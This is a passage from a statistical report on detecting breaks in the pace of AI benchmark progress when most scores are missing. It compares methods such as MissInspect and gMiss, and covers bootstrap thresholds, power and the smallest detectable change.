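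MissCUSUM uses the order of the observations but not the time between them. This is harmless when the series is flat on each side of the break. For a slope break, the analyst needs the release dates, because two scores from 12 months apart after the break are far more useful than two from the same week.

### Combining the series with MissInspect

In a single series, the MissCUSUM statistic changes only where there is a score, so a long gap can leave the break date uncertain. Other series may have scores in that gap that narrow the range of possible dates. At best, the combined data place a level break between the last scored release before it and the first scored release after it.

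MissInspect, the full method of Follain and colleagues, adds the series together with different weights. It starts with a set of weights and calculates the pattern they produce over time. It then gives more weight to series that follow this pattern, shrinks all the weights and sets the smallest to zero. It repeats these steps until the weights settle, then takes the peak of the combined series as the break date.

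If series b changes by θ_b and the probability of observing each of its scores is p_b, the ideal weight is proportional to θ_b·√p_b. The difficulty of finding the date depends on the sum of squared changes multiplied by observation rates:

Σ θ_b² · p_b

For example, a benchmark that jumps by 4 points and has scores for 10% of models contributes 16 · 0.1 = 1.6. A benchmark that jumps by 2 points and has scores for 40% of models contributes the same amount, 4 · 0.4 = 1.6. In the simulations, doubling the change and cutting the observation rate to a quarter left the accuracy of the weights almost unchanged. The observation rate of series without a change made almost no difference.

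The formula can help decide which gaps to fill with new evaluations. Extra scores are most useful on benchmarks where a change would be large compared with the noise. Follain and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate the date of a break much more accurately than MissInspect when the series that change do so by similar amounts. The proof assumes that a break exists.

One example in the paper has coverage close to that of the AI score matrix, with 20% of values observed. It has 100 series over 250 dates, and 10 of the series change after date 100. One changing series, taken on its own, had its largest value between dates 217 and 228, more than 100 dates too late. MissInspect estimated the break at date 90. However, the example has about 5,000 observed values, nearly four times as many as Ho and colleagues' matrix.

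### MissInspect against filling the gaps

Follain and colleagues compared MissInspect with a method that filled in the matrix's missing values and then searched for a break. The simulations had 2,000 series over 1,200 dates, with a break at date 400. The table shows the average error in the estimated break date when the square root of the sum of squared changes was 2.

| Series that change | Average share observed | MissInspect error | Error after filling gaps |
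|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 45 | 295 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 125 | 449 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 9.4 | 357 |

Guessing a date at random would give an average error of 333. At 10% coverage, filling the gaps was only slightly better than guessing when three series changed, and worse when all 2,000 did. Filling them worked reasonably well only when half the data remained and the change was concentrated in a few series.

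The researchers had first tried filling each gap with the average on its side of a provisional break, finding a new break in the filled data, and repeating. This method performed badly because the filled values matched the provisional date and kept the search close to it. An analyst who fills gaps in AI data separately before and after April 2024 would bias the search towards that date in the same way.

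The simulations show convincingly that using only the observed values works better than filling gaps, but their error sizes do not apply to AI data. Even at 10% coverage, each simulated date had about 200 observed values, while an average AI model has seven scores. The simulated matrix had about 240,000 values, roughly 180 times as many as Ho and colleagues' matrix.

The paper's example from ocean science is closer in structure to a set of AI scores. It combines 7,369 carbon measurements from 16 cores drilled into the sea floor, covering 6,295 different times. Only about 7% of the combinations of core and time have a value, which is similar to the coverage in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection of AI scores. The most prominent break was at 6.13 million years ago, and earlier research had already identified a rapid change in ocean currents at that time. This much missing data was therefore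 manageable, though the example had thousands of dates and an AI series has only a few dozen.

### Turning MissInspect into a test

MissInspect always returns a date, even for a series with no break. Liu and Chen turned it into a test by shuffling the observations 300 times and comparing the original statistic with the shuffled ones. They simulated 200 observations with a break a third of the way through, and also tried their own graph-based test, gMiss. These are the results for a change in level across 100 series, each with an observation rate between 50% and 90%:

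| Distribution of the data | Power of MissInspect | Power of gMiss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 91% |
| Heavy-tailed (t with 3 degrees of freedom) | 15% | 68% |
| Skewed (lognormal) | 13% | 88% |

The size of the change differed between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. MissInspect worked well on normal data but had little power when extreme values were common. An AI model with an extreme score could cause a similar loss of power, which is a reason to transform the scores and use noise distributions with heavier tails.

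gMiss has a different weakness for AI data. It includes the mask in what it tests, so a change in which benchmarks evaluators use can trigger an alarm even if progress is steady. Liu and Chen designed it to detect any change in the observed data and did not systematically study changes in the mask alone. With AI benchmarks, where turnover is constant, an alarm would be hard to interpret.

Part of gMiss measures the distance between two observations using only the variables recorded for both. In AI data, that overlap would often be small. If every model had seven scores on benchmarks picked at random from 38, two models would share 1.3 benchmarks on average, and 21% of pairs would share none. The method gives those pairs the median distance, regardless of how similar the two models are.

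### Shared errors and gaps that depend on scores

The theory behind MissInspect assumes that errors in different series are independent. Release effects break this assumption. Suppose each benchmark jumps by d, each score has a separate noise variance of 1, and the release effect has a variance of 0.5, as in the earlier examples. With seven scores, the squared signal-to-noise ratio for one model would be 7d² if the errors were independent. The correct value is

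7d² / (1 + 7 · 0.5) ≈ 1.6d²

Follain and colleagues' correction for correlated errors multiplies the ideal weights by the inverse of the error covariance matrix, but they warn that this matrix can be difficult to estimate. In AI data, a single release-effect variance is a much simpler assumption than a separate correlation for every pair of benchmarks.

The correction also draws information from benchmarks where progress did not jump. Suppose only coding progress jumps, and a model has one coding score and six others. The other six help estimate the release effect, and subtracting that estimate lowers the noise variance of the coding score from 1.5 to about 1.1. If every benchmark jumps together, no unchanged scores are left to estimate the release effect, so it stays in the noise.

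Another assumption is that each series has a constant observation rate. A benchmark with scores for 40% of early models and none of the later ones has an average rate of 20%, but it contributes nothing to a MissCUSUM comparison across the changeover. The analyst should therefore use the number of scores before and after each date, not the average coverage.

Follain and colleagues also discuss data in which whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. If none of the series that change has data on both sides of the break, finding it may be impossible. They consider a milder case in which all values above 1 are missing. Suppose scores have a mean of 0 before a break, a mean of 1 after it, and a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The observed scores then average −0.29 before the break and 0.20 after it, so the observed jump is about half the real one. The share of scores observed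 falls from 84% to 50%.

A similar loss could occur if evaluators stopped reporting benchmarks on which new models score close to 100%. A sudden improvement would push more scores past this cutoff, so some of the scores that would show the improvement would go unreported. Modelling the cutoff would recover some of that evidence, provided evaluators applied it consistently and the analyst knew what it was.

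### Changes in correlation and multiple breaks

Progress can also change without affecting the averages. For example, previously unrelated mathematics and coding scores might begin to rise and fall together across models. The method of Londschien and colleagues tests for such changes in correlation by comparing the likelihood of one correlation structure for the whole record with that of separate structures before and after a candidate date.

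Missing scores are especially harmful to this comparison because a correlation requires both values in a pair. If each value has an independent 50% chance of being present, only a quarter of pairs are complete. Calibration by shuffling would also be slow, because every shuffled dataset would need new estimates of the correlation structure at each candidate date. Liu and Chen left the method out of their simulations for this reason.

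The AI score matrix is probably too sparse for this method. The 38 benchmarks form 703 pairs, and at 19% coverage an average pair would share only about seven of the 179 models if the gaps were random. Splitting those seven models into two periods leaves three or four to estimate each correlation. The analyst would first have to combine the benchmarks into a few broad skills. Even then, a change in correlation would not show whether progress had sped up.

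Liu and Safikhani's *Change Point Detection with Missing Values* provides software for finding several level breaks in one dataset. The software divides the data into blocks, fills the gaps within each block and picks candidate dates with a fused lasso, which penalises differences between neighbouring blocks and so reports a change only where it improves the fit enough. The software then fills the gaps again using the candidate dates and searches for breaks to remove.

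Filling within periods avoids some of the mixing caused by an average over the whole record. But the method still relies on filled values, and Liu and Chen note that it does not provide an overall test with a p-value. It also assumes that the gaps are completely random and that scores are flat between breaks, so steady AI progress would look like many small level breaks.

The example in the software's manual has 1,000 dates, 50 series, two breaks and 30% of values missing. The jump size is 50 and the noise variance is 1, so the breaks are easy to see. Each block contains 30 dates. Epoch AI's April 2024 result used a frontier series of only 17 models, which would fit into one block with no neighbouring block to compare it with.

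## How should the alarm threshold be set, and how much power remains?

Published thresholds for joint changepoint tests do not fit AI data. *sysbreak* (2026) describes software that tests for breaks shared by several series. Its standard thresholds depend only on how many parameters can change, how many breaks the analyst allows, and how much of the record the search leaves out at each end. The threshold would therefore be the same for a full score matrix and one that is 80% empty, and it would not change with stitching or frontier selection.

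The alternative is to simulate steady progress many times and see how large the statistic becomes by chance. This works only if the analyst applies the same steps to every simulated dataset as to the real one.

### Simulating the whole analysis

A bootstrap creates many artificial datasets from the real one. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) recommends always using one to set thresholds, even where a formula exists. For pooled AI benchmarks, the steps are:

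1. Fit a model with no break to the observed scores. It needs a trend, release effects, noise in individual scores, and a baseline and loading for each benchmark.
2. Simulate a new trend from this model, a new release effect for every AI model, and a new score for every observed cell. Keep the real release dates and the real mask.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the simulated scores, including any stitching, frontier selection, gap filling and search over dates.
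4. Record the largest value of the test statistic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the 5% threshold.

Epoch AI's April 2024 result used 17 record-setting models out of 149. An easy mistake in step 3 is to simulate scores only on those 17 release dates, which leaves out the selection of records. Simulating all 149 models lets different ones set records in each run. If releases become more frequent, the simulated frontier then rises faster for that reason alone, and the threshold accounts for this.

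Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress but kept a fixed slope ratio as their threshold, which gave false alarms 38% of the time on average. If they had instead used the ratio that only 5% of those simulations exceeded, the false alarm rate would have been 5% under the same assumptions, but the test would have had less power. They call their method "ad hoc" and suggest more principled ones from time-series statistics.

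The simulations also give a p-value. If B is the number of simulated datasets,

p = (1 + number of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

For example, if 30 of 1,000 simulated statistics match or exceed the real one, the p-value is 31/1001, or 3.1%.

A limited number of simulations leaves some random error in the threshold. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of a 5% false-alarm rate is

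√(0.05 · 0.95 / 1000) ≈ 0.0069

or about 0.7 percentage points. The actual rate could easily be 4% or 6%. With 10,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.2 points.

### Errors that persist from one release to the next

More simulations do not help if the no-break model is wrong. A common mistake is to simulate errors that are independent over time when real errors persist. A year in which developers concentrate on coding, for example, can then look like a change in the pace of AI progress.

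Climate researchers have the same problem, because warm months tend to follow warm months. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, simulated 672 months of temperatures with a constant warming rate and tested each series for acceleration at a nominal 5% level. The test's standard errors already included a common correction for persistent errors, but it still gave too many false alarms:

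| Correlation between errors in neighbouring months | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.1% |
| 0.9 | 20.8% |
| 0.95 | 31.0% |

With errors like those in the real temperature records, the correct threshold was 2.5 to 2.6 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. A simpler model of the errors gave a threshold of about 2.4, which would have given a false-alarm rate between 6% and 7%.

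AI series are far shorter, so estimates of persistence and of q, the rate at which the slope of a state-space model drifts, are much less reliable. An analyst can calculate the threshold for several plausible values of each and use the highest threshold. This protects against false alarms but reduces power.

The analyst can also test the bootstrap by simulating datasets with steady progress, running the complete procedure on each one and counting the false alarms. Vera-Valdés did this for a bootstrap that randomly reverses the signs of the errors around the fitted trend. Reversing the signs separately for each month destroyed the correlation between months, and the false-alarm rate was 9% to 11%. Reversing them in blocks of ten months preserved most of the correlation and lowered the rate to about 6%.

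### When to simulate the mask

Keeping the real mask is reasonable if the gaps depend only on dates, for example because a benchmark did not exist before 2024. If the gaps depend on scores, different scores would have produced different gaps. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) concludes that the mask should not be held fixed across repeated samples unless scores are missing completely at random.

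Suppose evaluators retire a benchmark once a model scores 90% on it. The best score starts at 70% and rises by two points a month, so the trend reaches 90% in month 10. In one simulation, the month 7 model has a release effect of +6 points and reaches 90% three months early. If the analyst reused the mask of missing scores from the real data, the simulation would still include scores for months 8 to 10, which evaluators would never have collected. The analyst should instead apply the retirement rule to the simulated scores.

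The simulation should also reproduce other rules that affect which scores exist or when models are released. If evaluators run a hard benchmark only on models that pass an easier one, it should include hard scores only for models whose simulated easy scores pass. If developers wait for a good result before releasing a model, it has to simulate the release dates too.

Nobody outside the developers knows their rules for publishing scores. The analyst can still recalculate the threshold under a few assumed rules, such as developers withholding half of all below-trend scores from some date onwards, and see how much it rises. If a break is significant only under the assumption that developers publish every score, the evidence for it is weak.

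### Shuffling whole models with gMiss

Shuffling the observations is another way to set a threshold, and it does not require a model of steady progress. If nothing changed over time, every order of the observations was equally likely, so the real order should not give an unusually large statistic. Liu and Chen's graph-based test, gMiss, uses this idea. For AI data, each observation would be one model's column of the score matrix and its mask.

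gMiss fills each gap with a weighted average of up to three observed values on either side, giving nearer values more weight. After every shuffle it refills the gaps and rebuilds the graph that links similar observations. A second graph uses distances that do not depend on the order, so gMiss builds it once and only relabels it.

Refilling the gaps prevents the false alarms that local averaging otherwise causes. In simulations, gMiss had a false-alarm rate close to 5%, whether the gaps were completely random or depended on observed values. It detected a change in level 69% of the time, compared with 57% for the graph test after mean filling.

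Liu and Chen also compared gMiss with MissInspect on smaller sets of series and on changes in spread. The table shows results for normally distributed data with 50% to 90% of each series observed. A date counts as correct if it is within 10 positions of the true break in a sequence of 200.

| Change | Number of series | gMiss: power | gMiss: detected with correct date | MissInspect: power | MissInspect: detected with correct date |
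|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10 | 69% | 49% | 77% | 51% |
| Level | 100 | 91% | 77% | 92% | 53% |
| Spread | 10 | 36% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Spread | 100 | 65% | 32% | 6% | 1% |

With only 10 series, which is closer to a typical set of AI benchmarks, MissInspect was slightly better at finding a change in level. It could not find changes in spread, which it was not designed to detect.

Liu and Chen prove that the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the stated level if the observations, including their masks, are independent and the test uses every possible order. In practice the test uses a random sample of orders. Dividing the number of exceedances by the number of shuffles, as Liu and Chen do, then makes p-values too small by about one over the number of shuffles (*Permutation p-values should never be zero*, 2016). With their 300 shuffles, a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of up to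 5.3%. The p-value formula given earlier avoids this by adding one to both counts.

AI scores violate the assumptions much more seriously because they rise over time. Suppose ten models have steadily rising scores. Of the 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five, the chronological split gives the largest increase because it puts the five lowest scores first. A shuffling test that compares the two halves would therefore find a break, with a p-value of 1/252, or 0.4%, even though progress was steady.

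Subtracting a fitted trend before shuffling removes most of this problem, but which scores are missing still depends on release order. Old models have scores on old benchmarks and new models on new ones. Once evaluators retire a benchmark, gMiss fills all its later gaps from the same last three scores, so every later model gets an identical value on that benchmark, and those models form a cluster in the graph. Shuffling scatters the gaps, so the filled values vary, and the real order looks unusual by comparison even if progress was steady.

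Releases may not be independent either, since successive models from one company often share data and training methods. For AI benchmarks, simulating from a no-break model is therefore safer than shuffling, although it requires more assumptions about normal progress.

### Smooth acceleration can look like a break

The meaning of an alarm also depends on the no-break model. Most tests use a single straight line as that model, so if progress speeds up gradually, they will report a break even though the pace never changed suddenly. Vera-Valdés proves that for a wide class of smoothly accelerating trends, the probability of this false alarm approaches 100% as the record gets longer.

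Suppose the pace of progress rises steadily from 5 to 19 points a year over four years. The best fit with two connected lines has slopes of 8.5 and 15.5 points a year, with the break at the midpoint of the record. With 17 evenly spaced scores, a noise standard deviation of 2 points and a threshold of 3.0 standard errors, the test would report a break at least 88% of the time.

Those slopes almost match the 8.3 and 15.5 points a year in Epoch AI's April 2024 result, and that break is only four months after the middle of the record. The slopes therefore can't show whether the acceleration was sudden. But Epoch AI's frontier series doesn't follow this smooth curve closely. It jumped in early 2022 and then rose slowly for two years.

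An analyst who wants evidence of a sudden change has to compare the break with a smooth curve. This is much harder than comparing it with a straight line, because two connected lines can reproduce 94% of the variation that steady curvature adds to a linear trend. Adding a quadratic term to the no-break model cuts the signal from a slope break in the middle of the record to a quarter of its size, and restoring it would take 16 times as many scores.

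This helps explain why several smooth curves did almost as well as a split between reasoning and non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's comparison. Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations may be continuous and need methods designed to detect them.

If the question is only whether progress has sped up, the analyst can test for curvature directly. Vera-Valdés tested global temperatures this way, using a quadratic term, a gentler t·log(t) curve, and a curve with its shape estimated from the data. The first two gave similar answers, but estimating the shape made the test much less precise. Choosing one curve in advance is therefore better for short AI series.

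### How missing scores and a date search reduce power

The standardised signal of a break is its true size divided by the standard error of its estimate. For a two-sided test, if the signal is well above zero,

power ≈ Φ(signal − threshold)

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, as before. A signal of 3.0 gives 85% power at the usual 5% threshold of 1.96.

If only 40% of the scores remain, and all scores are independent and equally informative, the signal falls to 3.0 · √0.4, or 1.90. A search over dates reduces power further by raising the threshold. The table uses a threshold of 3.0 for the search:

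| Scores available | Signal | Power at a date chosen in advance | Power when searching for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 | 85% | 50% |
| 40% | 1.90 | 48% | 14% |

The values in the last column are slightly too low, because a search can also raise an alarm at a date near the true one. The threshold of 3.0 is realistic for a record of moderate length. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100,000 series of annual temperatures with a constant warming rate. Searching for the date of a change raised the 5% threshold from 2.0 to 3.1.

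The power that remains also depends on which scores are missing. Suppose a flat series has a level break with 50 scores on each side, a signal of 3.0, and no release effects. If 20 scores remain on each side, power at a known date is 48%, as in the table. If 35 remain before the break and only 5 after it, power is 24%, although the total is still 40. The second pattern is common in AI data.

Missing scores can reduce power less when all of a model's scores share a release effect. Suppose the release effect has a variance of 3, each score has a separate noise variance of 7, and every model loses six of its ten scores. The variance of a model's average rises only from 3.7 to 4.75, so the signal falls from 3.0 to 2.65 and power at a known date is still 75%. Power would fall much further if 60% of the models were missing instead.

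### The smallest detectable change

The analyst can work out before testing how large a break would have to be for the test to find it. For 80% power, the smallest detectable change is

(threshold + 0.84) · standard error

The standard error depends on the release dates, the mask and the noise, but not on whether a break occurred. In the three-benchmark example, the standard error of a shared slope change at month 6 was 0.80 points a month. With a threshold of 1.96, the smallest detectable change is about 2.2 points a month, so a pace of one point a month would have to more than triple to be detected. Calculating this before running the test would show that it cannot reliably detect a doubling.

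For a more complicated analysis, the analyst can add a break to the bootstrap simulations and count how often the complete procedure detects it. Trying several break sizes shows which one gives 80% power.

Beaulieu and colleagues calculated the smallest detectable change in the rate of global warming. In one of their temperature records, warming from 2013 to 2023 looked 53% faster than from 1970 to 2012, but an increase of 107% would have been needed to reach the threshold. A true increase of 107% would still be missed half the time, because random error would put the estimate below the threshold. For 80% power, the increase would have to be about 137%. Their negative result therefore doesn't rule out a large acceleration.

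### More benchmarks, more models or more time

The same calculation can compare ways of improving the data. Suppose one model comes out each month, with 36 months of data before a possible slope break and six months after it. Each model has seven scores, with the same variances as in the last example, so its average lies within about 2 index points of the trend (one standard deviation). Before the break, progress runs at 15.5 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the period after April 2024. With a search threshold of 3.0, the smallest detectable changes are:

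| Available data | Smallest detectable increase, points a year | As a share of the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Six months after the break | 13.7 | 88% |
| 14 scores per model instead of seven | 12.8 | 83% |
| Unlimited scores per model | 11.9 | 77% |
| Twice as many models since the break | 10.9 | 71% |
| Twice as many models throughout | 9.7 | 62% |
| Three more months of data | 8.3 | 53% |
| Six more months of data | 5.9 | 38% |

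Doubling the number of benchmarks barely increases power because the release effect remains. Testing more of the models released since the break increases power more, and an analyst can do that immediately if evaluators have overlooked some. This gain requires the extra models to have independent release effects and show the same acceleration. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

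Waiting helps most because later scores also lie further from the break. *Off-line detection of multiple change points with the Filtered Derivative with p-Value* (2010) gives a formula for the power to detect a slope change at a known date. With A evenly spaced scores on each side, Δ months apart, the signal from a slope change g is

g · Δ · √(A(A² − 1)) / (σ · √24)

where σ is the noise standard deviation. Doubling the time covered on each side multiplies the signal by about 2.8. Adding independent series with the same break would require eight times as many series to have that effect.

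Epoch AI estimated that progress accelerated in 2024 by 90% on its capabilities index and by 40% on METR's time horizon. In the example, a new 90% increase would be detectable after about six months, but a 40% increase would take nearly a year. If the model also allows a sudden jump, the smallest increase detectable after six months rises from 13.7 to about 22 points a year, even at the same threshold. Waiting for more data also helps less if the pace of progress drifts.

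A search that leaves out the last 15% of the 42-month record would miss this six-month-old break. Beaulieu and colleagues left out only 10% at each end.

Reducing the noise can be as useful as collecting more data. Vera-Valdés adjusted the temperature records for El Niño and solar activity and found acceleration in three of five datasets after allowing for repeated testing. Without those adjustments, none of the five showed it. For AI scores, an analyst could adjust for known differences in testing software or in how much computation a model used to answer.

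Testing again after every release adds another chance of a false alarm. Vera-Valdés repeated the temperature test on 432 overlapping periods, each one month longer than the last, and set the threshold using the largest statistic across all of them. This delayed the first detection by six to seven and a half years in the three datasets that still showed acceleration. An analyst who checks AI progress after each release should likewise take the largest statistic across all test dates in every simulation, re-estimating any stitched index with only the scores available at each date.
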